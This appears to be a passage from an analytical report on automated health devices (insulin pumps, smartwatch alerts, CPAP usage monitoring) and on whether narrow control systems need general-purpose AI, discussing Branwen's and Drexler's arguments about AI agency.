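In 2013, patients and their families began working together online, under the slogan #WeAreNotWaiting, to build automatic insulin dosing systems that manufacturers did not yet sell. Patients could already wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, but they had to read one and adjust the other by hand, even in the middle of the night. *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes* attributes the movement to frustration with slow progress, high prices and products that users couldn't adapt to their needs.

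Dana Lewis, who has diabetes and says she had no medical or technical background, helped create the system that became OpenAPS and published the design so others could build it. Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and other volunteers developed Loop for the iPhone in 2015. According to *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, Loop at first worked only with certain Medtronic pumps that accepted unsecured remote commands. A small radio device passed the phone's instructions to the pump.

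Patients could control their own pumps because of a security weakness. The same weakness could in principle let a nearby stranger send commands to a pump, so a manufacturer had a good reason to fix it. But a fix that blocks strangers also blocks patients, unless the manufacturer gives them a secure way to connect.

Regulators had not approved these systems. *Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine* recounts that in 2019 the FDA warned people against unauthorised devices after a patient received an accidental overdose of insulin. The warning was reasonable, because users who build their own systems can make mistakes that a manufacturer would catch, and no company is accountable for the result.

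Better evidence came from a randomised trial of 97 children and adults in New Zealand. HCPLive's *Open Source AID Systems Can Improve Glycemic Control in Both Children* reports a 14-point advantage in time in range over a sensor and pump that did not communicate. The advantage in the Control-IQ trial was 11 points, but its participants were different, so the comparison doesn't show that the patients' software is better. The researchers also used a modified version of the software, and a system that someone sets up alone at home may be less reliable.

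The FDA later cleared a version of Loop from Tidepool, a non-profit. Lal and colleagues argue that open code is a safety feature, since anyone can inspect it and users record faults in public. Lewis is one of the team, so they aren't neutral, but the argument is sound as long as enough competent people do inspect the code. They also note that patients achieved automated dosing that didn't require them to announce meals, and did so without artificial intelligence or machine learning. A fairly simple narrow system was enough, provided the user chose the settings well and still dealt with exercise and illness.

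### Whether the wearer gains power

An algorithm can probably manage most insulin dosing for many people. NIHR Cambridge Biomedical Research Centre's *Artificial pancreas proves ‘life-changing’ for very young children with type 1 diabetes* (2022) describes how parents previously had to check their child's glucose on a monitor and adjust the pump themselves. With a hybrid system, they handle only the mealtime doses, and the algorithm sets the others. In the trial by Brown and colleagues, glucose control improved most overnight, when a parent or patient would otherwise have had to wake up. Those results don't measure sleep, but a family that trusts the pump overnight can use the time for something else.

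The wearer also keeps much of the control after delegating dosing to the software. CamAPS FX aims for a glucose level of 104 mg/dL by default but accepts any target from 80 to 200, according to *Closed-loop therapy*, a 2025 review. The wearer can use "Boost" or "Ease Off" to make the software deliver more or less insulin for a while, or switch to manual control.

The manufacturer still makes choices that affect the wearer's health and that the wearer can't see. Many commercial algorithms are trade secrets. Close Concerns describes a December 2025 study of young people who rarely gave themselves meal boluses. Those using Control-IQ spent 22 per cent of the time with glucose above 250 mg/dL, compared with 29 per cent for similar users of Omnipod 5. A family choosing between the two can't easily predict this difference from the sales material, and after buying a pump they can't replace its algorithm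 with a better one.

Open-source systems let users change far more, but that takes knowledge and time. OpenAPS has more adjustable settings than any other system, and Lal and colleagues acknowledge that few specialists know how best to set them. There is no official support line. Insulin pump manufacturers have a stronger safety argument for limiting what owners can do with their machines than John Deere had for restricting tractor repair, since a mistaken setting can kill the owner. That risk is a good reason to test settings and warn users about them, but it doesn't justify keeping the algorithm secret.

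Some people don't want to hand over the work at all. Type1Better's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?* notes that many find it complicated to give up a large part of their daily management. They may have good reason, because someone who has calculated doses for twenty years often knows things about their body that the software can't measure. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023) argue in *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”* that people manage diabetes better when they can make decisions themselves instead of depending on occasional appointments. Optional automation fits this view well, particularly when users can announce one meal and leave the next to the software.

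Wearers could lose some of that freedom if they lose the skill of dosing by hand. Experience may have helped the 33 people who lost the automatic mode in the 2019 trial, since 80 per cent of the closed-loop group had used a pump before the trial. A child can start on CamAPS FX at the age of one, and may reach adulthood without working out a correction dose. None of the trials described here tested whether long-term users could still work one out. Until someone tests this, it seems sensible for clinics to have young users occasionally practise under supervision with the automation off, so that they can cope when a sensor or pump fails.

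## Wearables and home devices that report on their users

Unlike an insulin pump, which acts on the wearer's body, most health devices that people buy only measure and report, so their benefit or harm depends on who receives the report and what they do with it. For example, a heart alert may prompt the wearer to see a doctor, while a record of how long someone used a breathing machine may lead an insurer to stop paying for it.

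### How a watch detects an irregular pulse

In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart beat irregularly and sometimes fast. Blood can pool there and form a clot, which may travel to the brain. The condition makes a stroke five times as likely, according to Turakhia, Desai and colleagues in *Rationale and design of a large-scale, app-based study to identify cardiac arrhythmias*. Many people feel nothing, and because episodes come and go, a doctor who checks the pulse for a minute may find it normal.

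A watch can't observe the heart chambers directly. Apple (2020) explains that its watch shines green light into the wrist and measures how much comes back. Blood absorbs green light, so the signal changes with each pulse, and software records the time between pulses. Suppose four gaps in a row last 0.80, 0.82, 0.79 and 0.81 seconds. Each differs from the one before by about 0.02 seconds on average. If the gaps last 0.62, 1.05, 0.71 and 0.94 seconds, the average difference is 0.33 seconds, which looks much more like atrial fibrillation. Apple keeps its exact rule for classifying a reading secret, but it has published the steps that lead to an alert:

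1. Every two to four hours, the watch tries to record the pulse, and it succeeds only if the wearer is still enough. FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180042)* gives the length of a reading as one minute.
2. After an irregular reading, the watch records more often, with at least 15 minutes between readings.
3. If five out of six readings in a row are irregular within 48 hours, the wearer gets an alert.
4. If two readings are regular before that happens, the count starts again.

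The repeated checks reduce false alarms, since one odd minute may only reflect a few extra heartbeats. But five readings at least 15 minutes apart take an hour or more, so a single 20-minute episode can't trigger an alert. Uhe (2026), in *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration*, reports a similar limit from a trial of two smartwatches in recent stroke patients. Sensitivity, the share of true cases a device detects, depended largely on how long the episodes lasted and how long people wore the watch. *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, which pools earlier studies, gives an average sensitivity of 95 per cent, but a watch can't detect episodes that begin and end between readings.

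### The Apple Heart Study

*Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019) tested the alert on more than 400,000 Americans who already owned an Apple Watch. Apple paid for the study. Volunteers enrolled through an app and had to state that they had never had atrial fibrillation. The researchers offered a video consultation to anyone who got an alert. If the doctor agreed, they posted an electrocardiogram (ECG) patch, which records the heart's electrical activity for up to a week.

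| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Enrolled | 419,297 |
| Got an alert | 2,161 |
| Attended the first video visit | 945 |
| Were sent a patch | 658 |
| Returned a patch with usable data | 450 |
| Had atrial fibrillation on the patch | 153 |

Over a median of 117 days, only 0.52 per cent of participants got an alert. The rate was 0.16 per cent among people under 40 (Muoio, *Apple Heart Study results*) and 3.2 per cent among those aged 65 or over (*2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS Expert Collaborative Statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management*).

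Only about a fifth of the people who got an alert supplied usable patch data, and NEJM Journal Watch reports that 1,216 never attended the video visit. Some may have gone to their own doctor, and others may have dismissed the alert. Healio's *Apple Heart Study publication offers further insights on AF detection from wearables* (2019) adds that 15 per cent of those who answered a later survey said they'd had atrial fibrillation before enrolling, so some alerts were for a condition the person already knew about.

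The patch confirmed atrial fibrillation in 34 per cent of the people who returned usable data. This figure probably understates the accuracy of the alerts, because people put on the patch an average of 13 days after the alert, by which time an episode could have ended. Perez and colleagues therefore also looked at alerts that came while people were wearing the patch. The patch's ECG showed atrial fibrillation at the same moment for 84 per cent of those alerts. But everyone in this comparison had already had one alert, and a person who gets a second one soon afterwards is more likely to have the condition. The accuracy of a first alert is probably somewhere between the two figures.

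Only people who got alerts received patches, so the study couldn't show how many cases the watch missed. The researchers urgently contacted 20 participants, 18 of whom had atrial fibrillation with a heart rate above 200 beats a minute. Stanford Medicine (2019) reports that 76 per cent of surveyed people who got an alert contacted a study doctor or another provider.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

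An accurate device can still give mostly false alerts if few of its users have the condition it detects. Suppose 100,000 people wear a device with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent, meaning that 90 per cent of people with the condition get an alert and 98 per cent of people without it do not. If 1 per cent of the wearers, or 1,000 people, have the condition, 900 of them get an alert. So do 1,980 of the 99,000 people without it. Only 900 of the 2,880 alerts, or 31 per cent, are correct.

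In general, the share of alerts that are right is

*s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *p*))

where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* is the specificity and *p* is the share of wearers who have the condition. The same device gives very different results in different groups:

| Wearers with the condition | Right alerts per 100,000 wearers | Wrong alerts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
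| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 1,900 | 70% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |

For a rare condition, better specificity raises the share of correct alerts much more than better sensitivity does. In the group where 1 per cent have the condition, catching every case would raise that share only from 31 to 34 per cent. Apple gives its heart-rhythm alert a sensitivity of 88.6 per cent and a specificity of 99.3 per cent. With those figures, the same group would receive 886 correct alerts and 693 false ones, so 56 per cent would be correct.

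Repeated testing adds to the false alerts. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts* followed 3,820 people with high blood pressure in Japan who used an ECG monitor at home for three months. The device reported possible atrial fibrillation at least once for 1,700 of them, and doctors who examined the recordings confirmed it in 220, or 13 per cent. Even a low error rate can produce this many false alerts. If each reading had a 0.5 per cent chance of a false alert, and the errors were independent, a healthy person taking one reading a day for 90 days would have a 36 per cent chance of at least one.

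Doctors can deal with false alerts fairly simply by confirming the rhythm with a proper ECG before they treat anyone. The *2025 Japanese Heart Rhythm Society / Japanese Circulation Society Consensus Statement* warns against diagnosing or treating a patient based on a watch alert alone. Confirming the rhythm takes doctors' time, and patients worry while they wait.

### Blood-pressure alerts miss most cases

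In September 2025, the FDA cleared an Apple Watch feature that uses the same optical signal to check for signs of high blood pressure without a cuff. False alerts are less of a problem because high blood pressure is common, but the feature misses more than half of the people who have it. Epocrates' *Smartwatch hypertension alerts show promise but miss many cases* gives a sensitivity of 41.2 per cent and a false-alert rate of 7.7 per cent.

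Researchers at the universities of Utah and Pennsylvania combined Apple's error rates with a national health survey to work out what an alert would mean for different people. University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026) gives these results for adults who don't know of any high blood pressure:

| Group | Chance of high blood pressure before using the watch | After an alert | After no alert |
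|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |

An alert multiplies the odds of high blood pressure by 0.412/0.077, or about 5.35. For someone over 60, the odds before wearing the watch are 45 to 55, or 0.82. An alert raises them to 4.4, a probability of 81 per cent. Having no alert multiplies the odds by only 0.64, so an older person who has never had an alert still has about a one in three chance of high blood pressure.

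These calculations apply the same error rates to every group, and nobody followed watch owners to see who developed the condition. The main conclusion is still convincing, because a feature that misses 59 per cent of cases can't rule the condition out. People reassured by the lack of an alert may skip the cuff measurement that current American guidelines recommend every year from age 40.

### Whether alerts prevent strokes

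The best evidence on heart alerts comes from EQUAL, a Dutch randomised trial reported in *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned 437 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke to six months with an Apple Watch or to ordinary care. Doctors found new atrial fibrillation in 9.6 per cent of the watch group and 2.3 per cent of the others, or one extra diagnosis for every 14 people given a watch.

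TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* describes a medical service built around a watch. Participants recorded a 30-second ECG when they had symptoms or got an alert, and two cardiac nurses reviewed the recordings within 24 hours. People who buy the same watch in a shop don't get this review. Of 37 people with at least one recording first labelled as atrial fibrillation, 20 turned out to have it.

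All the patients with a diagnosis started anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. The trial was too small to show whether this prevented strokes. Among 1,000 similar people, the watch would lead to about 73 extra diagnoses. If each had a 2 per cent yearly risk of stroke and the drugs cut it by 60 per cent, treatment would prevent about 0.9 strokes a year. For the 219 people in the watch group, that is about one stroke prevented every five years. In the trial, the watch group had one stroke and one cardiovascular death, and the control group had two heart attacks.

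An estimated risk of 2 per cent may also be too high for these patients. More than half of those diagnosed in the watch group had no symptoms, and brief episodes that only a watch detects may be less dangerous than those that bring people to a clinic. EBSCO's *Apple to Oranges* argues that early detection is still likely to help because the risk of stroke recurs every year, so each year of treatment adds benefit. This is reasonable for patients at high risk, but it assumes that the episodes are dangerous enough to justify the bleeding risk. Earlier trials of other screening methods had mixed results, according to TCTMD. A randomised trial described in UCSF's *Can AI Boost A-Fib Detection and Diagnose Over Standard Monitoring?* (2026) will test a home blood-pressure monitor that also detects atrial fibrillation, but its stated goal is faster diagnosis, which may not mean fewer strokes.

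### Breathing machines that report to the insurer

In an editorial in the medical journal that published the Apple Heart Study, Edward Campion and John Jarcho warned that personal health data have considerable financial value and that companies have repeatedly violated privacy, according to Healio. An insurer can also use a patient's data to decide what to pay for without any violation, if a contract allows it.

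Machines that treat sleep apnoea are the clearest example. In the most common form of the condition, the throat closes repeatedly during sleep, and the usual treatment is a bedside machine that keeps it open by blowing air through a mask. Many of these machines have a modem that sends the hours of use to the manufacturer's server each day. The clinic and the company that supplied the machine can see the record, and the supplier can pass it to the insurer as proof of use.

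Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, first pays for a trial of about three months. It generally keeps paying only if a doctor confirms that the treatment helps and a record shows at least 4 hours of use on 70 per cent of nights within a 30-day period. Many private insurers have similar rules.

A threshold like this can pass a patient who uses the mask less than one who fails. A patient who wears it for 3 hours and 50 minutes every night totals 115 hours in 30 days but has no qualifying nights. Another who wears it for exactly 4 hours on 21 nights, and not at all on the other nine, passes with 84 hours.

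Insurers have a good case for checking whether patients use their machines. Many people find the mask uncomfortable and give up, and other members usually pay for the unused machine through their premiums. With a usage record, a clinic can also find out early that a mask leaks or the pressure is wrong, and fix the problem while the patient is still willing to try.

Patients object that the rule is hardest on people who are struggling with the treatment. A person with insomnia may sleep for less than four hours, and a bad cold can make the mask unbearable for a week. Those who lose the machine still have sleep apnoea. Some patients also didn't know they were being monitored. In 2018, the American news organisation ProPublica described one such man, whose machine had been sending data on his use to his doctor, the manufacturer, the supplier and his insurer.

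Both sides have a point, but insurers could get most of the benefit without a fixed cut-off. An insurer could test whether the threat of losing payment makes people use the machine more by randomly assigning new patients to either the usual rule or a phone call from a nurse after several bad nights. It should compare sleepiness and blood pressure as well as hours of use, since a patient can add hours by wearing the mask while watching television.

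### Rewards for tracked activity

Some life and health insurers offer discounts or gifts to customers who share their step counts, and some employers do the same through staff health plans. The companies hope the rewards will get people moving and lower the cost of claims. Customers who would have walked anyway get a cheaper policy.

American rules generally let an employer's health plan reward people for meeting activity or health goals, with rewards worth up to 30 per cent of the cost of individual cover. If a medical condition makes a goal unreasonable for someone, the plan must offer them another way to earn the reward. If cover costs $9,000 a year, the reward can reach $2,700, and for an employee who refuses to share the data, losing it is hard to distinguish from a fine.

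The evidence for savings is weak. Randomised trials of workplace wellness programmes at the University of Illinois and at BJ's, a chain of warehouse shops, found no clear improvement in clinical measures or medical spending. Neither trial tested step tracking alone, so a well-designed reward for walking might do better. In the Illinois trial, employees who chose to take part already had lower medical bills than those who didn't, so a programme can appear to save money just because healthier people join it.

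The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors and health insurers but usually not a watch company that collects readings directly from its customers. European data protection law treats health data as sensitive whoever holds them, and normally requires explicit consent or another specific legal ground for using them. Consent means less when an employer asks for it, because staff may fear the consequences of refusing.

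### Assistants that read the whole record

A heart alert covers one condition and can't answer questions about it. General-purpose assistants can now read a person's wearable data together with their medical records. OpenAI introduced such a service, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026 and says it isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment.

Suppose a 27-year-old gets a blood-pressure alert. Her watch shows the same message it would show a 70-year-old, but an assistant could explain that about half of such alerts are false at her age, point out that her last cuff reading was normal, ask whether she has started a new medicine, and help her prepare for an appointment. It has these advantages over a narrow alert because it can combine sources and handle questions that no designer listed in advance.

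The same breadth makes an assistant harder to test. Sensitivity and specificity measure an alert's accuracy, but an assistant's answer also depends on what the person asks and leaves out. Researchers at the University of Oxford gave members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what was wrong and where to seek help. Those who used a language model did no better than those who used their usual sources, although the models usually named a relevant condition when the researchers gave them the full scenario. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may respond with better questions.

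Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health and found that it recognised textbook emergencies such as a stroke but often understated the urgency of less obvious ones. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, so the results don't show how often real users get bad advice. The results are still a good reason not to let an assistant talk someone out of seeking urgent care. A more useful trial would give people with real alerts either the standard message or an assistant, and count how many people got a correct diagnosis and how many visits were unnecessary.

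### Wellness products and medical devices

In both the United States and Europe, how the law treats a health product depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A low-risk product that only encourages a healthy lifestyle can usually be sold in the United States without FDA review. Software meant to detect a disease is normally a medical device. The FDA put Apple's heart-rhythm alert in Class II, the middle of its three risk classes.

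The European Union's Medical Device Regulation makes a similar distinction. It does not cover software for lifestyle and well-being, but it generally places software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess that software before sale.

Regulators can treat the same measurement as a medical device or as a wellness feature. In July 2025, the FDA warned Whoop, which makes a fitness band, that its blood-pressure estimate was a medical device even though the company sold it as a wellness feature. In January 2026, the agency loosened its guidance so that some such estimates can count as wellness features if the company makes no claim to diagnose disease and meets other conditions. Buyers may not notice the difference, since the number on the wrist looks equally medical either way. General-purpose assistants make the distinction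 harder to draw, because a user can ask for a diagnosis whatever the maker's stated purpose.

Device rules mainly cover whether a product is safe and does what its maker claims. They don't settle whether an insurer may stop paying because of what the device records.

### Who reads the result

The four questions about power have very different answers for a private heart alert and for a breathing machine that reports to an insurer.

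| Question | Heart alert that only the wearer sees | Usage record that decides payment |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target? | The manufacturer, which chose five irregular readings out of six | The insurer, which chose 4 hours on 70 per cent of nights |
| Who can override? | The wearer, who can ignore the alert or turn it off | The insurer; the patient can appeal or pay for the machine |
| Who sees the data? | The wearer, and anyone the wearer chooses to show | The manufacturer, supplier, clinic and insurer |
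| Who must obey? | Nobody | The patient, who may otherwise lose the machine |

The watch's heart alert is more sophisticated than the software that counts hours on the breathing machine, but it gives nobody much power over the wearer. A patient whose breathing machine records too few hours can lose the treatment. If an insurer began to require a year of heart readings before selling a policy, the watch's sensor and software would stay the same, but turning off the alert would no longer be a private choice.

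Insurers could keep the usage record but give up some of this power. A low count could prompt a call from the clinic, and payment could stop only after someone had heard the patient's reasons and a doctor had judged whether the treatment was helping. The patient with 115 hours and no qualifying nights would probably keep the machine.

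## Whether the cases needed general-purpose AI

Of the main systems in the seven cases, only the language models at junctions and the health assistants relied on a general-purpose model. Some of the others did their job poorly, so they may have needed one. Whether they did depends partly on what the successful systems had that these lacked, and whether a general-purpose model could have supplied it.

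### Four conditions for a narrow system

A control loop needs a measurable target and an actuator strong enough to change what is measured. Feedback has to arrive before a mistake does much harm. Designers have to be able to list the likely disturbances so they can provide a sensor or a rule for each.

| Case | Measurable target | Effective actuator | Fast feedback | Disturbances designers could list | Result |
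|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic at signals | Yes, delay or queues | Yes, until the roads are full | Yes | Mostly | Modest gains in field trials |
| Crashes and other surprises at signals | Yes | Partly, since lights can't clear a wreck | Yes | Only some | Poor without extra information |
| Greenhouses | Yes, profit | Yes | Minutes for climate, months for the harvest | Mostly, but not pests | Often as good as skilled growers |
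| Dutch nitrogen permits | No, only an estimate | Yes for new barns, no for existing nitrogen | None for a single barn | Weather yes, court rulings no | Consistent, but too precise for one farm |
| Surat's emissions market | Yes, kilograms of dust | Yes, fines and permit prices | Daily readings, fines after weeks | Not the lockdown | Probably a large cut in emissions |
| Delhi's pollution stages | Yes, the air quality index | Weak | Daily, but weather hides the effect | Mostly | Unclear |
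| Insulin pumps | Yes, glucose | Partly, since a pump can't remove insulin | Readings in minutes, effects over hours | Yes, but the pump can't sense them all | Clear gain, largest at night |
| Heart alerts on a watch | Yes, an irregular pulse | None, because the wearer has to act | None | Mostly | More diagnoses, unknown effect on strokes |

Surat and Delhi both had a measurable target, and much of the difference between them comes from how far each could change what it measured. Plant owners in Surat could reduce the dust from their chimneys, and fines gave them a reason to. Delhi's commission can take some cars off the road, but it can't control the wind. Fast feedback seems to matter less. Surat's plants settled their accounts only every few weeks, and greenhouse teams waited months to learn their profit, although both had useful readings in the meantime.

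Insulin pumps are an exception to the pattern because they work even though insulin acts slowly and can only lower blood glucose. Wearers partly compensate by telling the pump about meals and exercise. AERIUS, the Dutch nitrogen calculator, is an exception for a different reason. Measurements cannot correct its estimate for a single barn, but permit offices still find it useful because it applies the same method to every applicant.

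Eight rows scored with the results already known can't prove a rule, so the conditions are better used as a checklist. They also show where a general-purpose model might help. It couldn't strengthen Delhi's actuator or measure the nitrogen that one barn adds to a heath. It might make some targets easier to measure. For example, a model that scores photographs could give greenhouse growers a rough measure of a plant's beauty, though they would then be producing plants to suit the model's scoring. A general-purpose model is most likely to help with disturbances that nobody listed.

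### Rare events

However many rules designers write, an emergency may still arise that nobody considered. Good average performance isn't enough in safety-critical work, since a system that works well for 999 days can kill someone on the thousandth. People cope with new events because they know a great deal about the world, including how floods, lorries and frightened animals tend to behave. General-purpose models have much of this knowledge, which narrow controllers almost entirely lack.

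Narrow programs can handle many of the events that designers can list. In *SignalClaw*, Lei, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write separate traffic-signal programs for emergency vehicles, incidents, buses and congestion. The finished system runs without the language model. A detector identifies the event, and a fixed order of priority selects the program, so if an ambulance and a bus arrive together, the ambulance's program runs.

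In simulations, the average delay for emergency vehicles was 11 to 19 seconds, compared with 42 to 72 seconds under the max-pressure rule. As in the test of Traffic-R1, much of the difference probably comes from detecting the ambulances at all, and here the detector got its information directly from the simulator. If the detector doesn't recognise an event, the program for normal traffic runs.

Surat's lockdown was not on the designers' list either, but the regulator had time to notice the problem and issue extra permits. People can supply the broad understanding when harm builds up over weeks, but the controller needs a safe default for harm that happens within seconds, because an operator and a language model may both be too slow.

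The case for general-purpose models is stronger when events last minutes or hours and there are too many for staff to handle. Suppose each of a city's 1,000 junctions has one unlisted event a month, and each event takes an operator 20 minutes. That is about 11 hours of work a day, which two people could share. With ten times as many events, the city would need around 110 hours of work a day, and a model that reliably handled half of those events would be valuable.

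### When sectors collide

A collection of narrow systems can fail even if each one works well. If better signals attract more driving, air pollution rises, but the traffic controller measures only the time saved and the pollution monitor only the pollution. Similarly, Dutch motorways and barns both add nitrogen to the same protected heaths. The more sectors a society automates separately, the more it seems to need something that can consider them together.

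Once people have put a value on each effect, though, the calculation takes no general intelligence. Suppose a new signal plan saves drivers 1,000 hours a day but leads to 50 kilograms more nitrogen oxides. Its net value is

*V* = 1,000 × *h* − 50 × *d*

where *h* is the value of an hour and *d* is the damage done by a kilogram. If *h* is €10 and *d* is €150, the plan is worth €2,500 a day. If *d* is €250, it does €2,500 more harm than good. A spreadsheet can work this out. A general-purpose model could find studies that suggest values for *h* and *d*, but a commuter and the parent of a child with asthma might still disagree about them, and the model would have no authority to settle the matter.

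Such choices arise even within traffic control. *EvoSignal* (2026) describes another project in which a language model writes signal programs. The best program can depend on whether it is judged by travel time, queue length or waiting time, so the search keeps programs with different strengths. In simulations, the default program cut waiting time by 17 to 49 per cent compared with the best of 12 other controllers in each scenario, while another program prioritised travel time and queues. Somebody at the city still has to choose which program to install.

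The objection is stronger when nobody knows that two systems affect each other. A general-purpose model given the records of several departments might detect such a link before officials who read only their own department's. This is plausible, but none of the trials in the seven cases tested it.

### The cost of a system for every task

Building a separate system for every task can be expensive. In the preprint *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, which uses policing as its main example, Relins and Birks (2026) explain that a narrow AI tool needs good labelled data, an established method and specialist engineers. Once a general-purpose model is available, a new use requires only writing a prompt.

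Suppose, using invented prices, that each narrow tool costs €100,000, while a general-purpose system costs €500,000 to set up and €2,000 to adapt to each task. The general system becomes cheaper at six tasks. For 200 tasks, it costs €900,000, while the narrow tools cost €20 million, more than a small town could afford.

But this comparison leaves out the cost of running the systems. A signal controller that makes a decision every ten seconds makes 8,640 a day, so 1,000 junctions need 8.64 million decisions a day. If each decision cost a tenth of a cent with a language model, the bill would be more than €3 million a year. Lei and colleagues' finished programs take microseconds per decision and need no language model. Manufacturers can also spread the cost of a narrow controller over many customers, for example when thousands of pumps use the same algorithm.

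The comparison also leaves out testing. Relins and Birks point out that the builders of a narrow tool have to define a correct answer before they can train the tool, so they can measure how often it is wrong. Free-text analysis often has no agreed standard of correctness, and good results in one use are weak evidence of good results in the next. Writing a prompt takes less work partly because the writer can skip defining correct answers and measuring errors.

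General-purpose models should therefore have their largest cost advantage in varied, occasional jobs that a person can check easily, such as drafting a letter about a permit. Most of the control tasks in the seven cases are frequent and repetitive, and some of their errors are dangerous.

### Branwen: tools that turn into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that competition might push users towards more independent AI even where a limited tool is good enough. Branwen expects agent AIs, which act on their own, to win out over tool AIs, which supply information and leave the action to a person.

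The first reason to remove a person from a decision is speed. If the person accounts for a share *s* of the time a decision takes, even infinitely fast software can make the process at most 1/*s* times as fast. If human approval takes half the time, the process can at most double in speed. As the software gets faster, the person takes up a larger share of the remaining time, so removing them brings a larger benefit.

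The second is learning. A greenhouse program that can brighten the lamps for a week and observe the plants will learn things it couldn't learn from old records. Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always act as a tool and only give advice.

He also doubts that advice is harmless, because people act on it. Suppose 4,000 drivers choose between two routes to work. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes *n*/100 minutes when *n* cars use it. The narrow road comes first on one route and second on the other. If the drivers split evenly, every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

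A navigation app then finds a very short link between the two narrow roads. Each driver saves time by taking it, so all 4,000 use both narrow roads, and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back alone, because a wide road takes 45 minutes and a narrow one takes 40. The app's advice is correct for each driver, but everyone's trip is now 15 minutes longer, a result known as Braess's paradox. Branwen notes that people regularly blame navigation apps for this kind of congestion, especially in Los Angeles.

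*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book about AI risk, says AI companies are making their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

The insulin pump supports the argument about speed, since patients gladly let it run without them at night. But the pump began to act on its own without becoming more general. Branwen's argument is mainly about the freedom to act, so it doesn't show that a pump or a traffic signal will need a model that can do unrelated tasks. Critics of the argument also see many options between giving advice and acting without limits. For example, a trading program can act faster than any person and still have strict limits on what it may buy.

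The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, a gap Branwen acknowledges. A pump can't collect that data by giving a child experimental overdoses. He also accepts that law and the fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. That pressure is probably stronger on tomato growers, who can lose customers to a cheaper rival, than on a city's traffic department, which has no competitor.

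### Many specialised services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler (2019) is less convinced that general agents have an advantage. He argues that people value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or caring for a patient, and that no single service needs every ability. Developers can instead build many focused systems, including some that help develop new ones.

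Drexler wants to keep development separate from the product. A greenhouse controller, for example, wouldn't rewrite itself while running the greenhouse. A development service would propose a new version, an independent service would look for faults, and the grower would install it only after testing. Drexler argues that this arrangement could eventually provide any service people want, so general agents that modify themselves "offer no compelling value".

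Like Aguirre, Drexler doesn't claim that narrow systems are enough. The AI services he proposes would together amount to general intelligence, and he describes the individual systems as specialised but not necessarily narrow. He also warns that services could help criminals or make products more addictive, and that several connected services might start to behave like an agent. He sees no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents, and thinks someone will probably build general agents unless others prevent it.

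Large language models have since weakened his picture. Developers can adapt one general model to many tasks, which is often much cheaper than training a new model for each. Services that look separate may therefore share the same model and the same faults. Critics also argue that some buyers have a strong reason to want general agents, since anyone who simply wants more money would like an agent that finds ways to earn it without further instructions.

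Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose a "society" of domain-specific models. Each would be a small language model trained on carefully chosen material from one field, together with an explicit map of how the field's concepts relate. For example, a coordinating model would divide a question about a new drug between a legal model and a biochemistry model, and the two models would then reconcile their answers.

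Belova and colleagues' main practical argument is that running only the small models a question needs should save energy, because most of the energy popular AI products use now goes to answering users. Some of the small models might even run on a phone. This is a good reason to build such a society, but the proposal is still a plan, and the coordinator could be a weak point. If the coordinator and two specialists were each right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 86 per cent of the time. The specialists' cross-checks would have to catch the remaining errors.

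Belova and colleagues themselves describe the coordinator as general-purpose, and a model trained on all of biochemistry could do far more than one bounded task, so the proposal also isn't a society of narrow systems.

### When to prefer a narrow tool

Relins and Birks recommend that public agencies choose a narrow tool whenever one can address the problem and the necessary data, methods and expertise are available. One reason is that narrow tools are easier to supervise. An officer who receives a probability that two faces match can weigh it against the other evidence. But to find a mistake in a long, fluent analysis, the officer may have to repeat the work, which uses up the time the model was supposed to save.

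They also want agencies to treat a system as general-purpose if a general-purpose model performs any step in it, however specialised the product looks. By this test, Wei and colleagues' traffic system is general-purpose because a language model interprets incidents, even though the system only adjusts signals.

Relins and Birks accept that a narrow tool often won't be viable. The data may not exist, the task may be too new, or development may cost too much. They ask agencies to record the reason in those cases. The rule seems sensible and should be easier to follow for signals and pumps, where good narrow tools already exist, than for police work that is largely reading and writing. Narrow tools can still be used badly, as Dutch law's reliance on tiny differences in AERIUS results shows.

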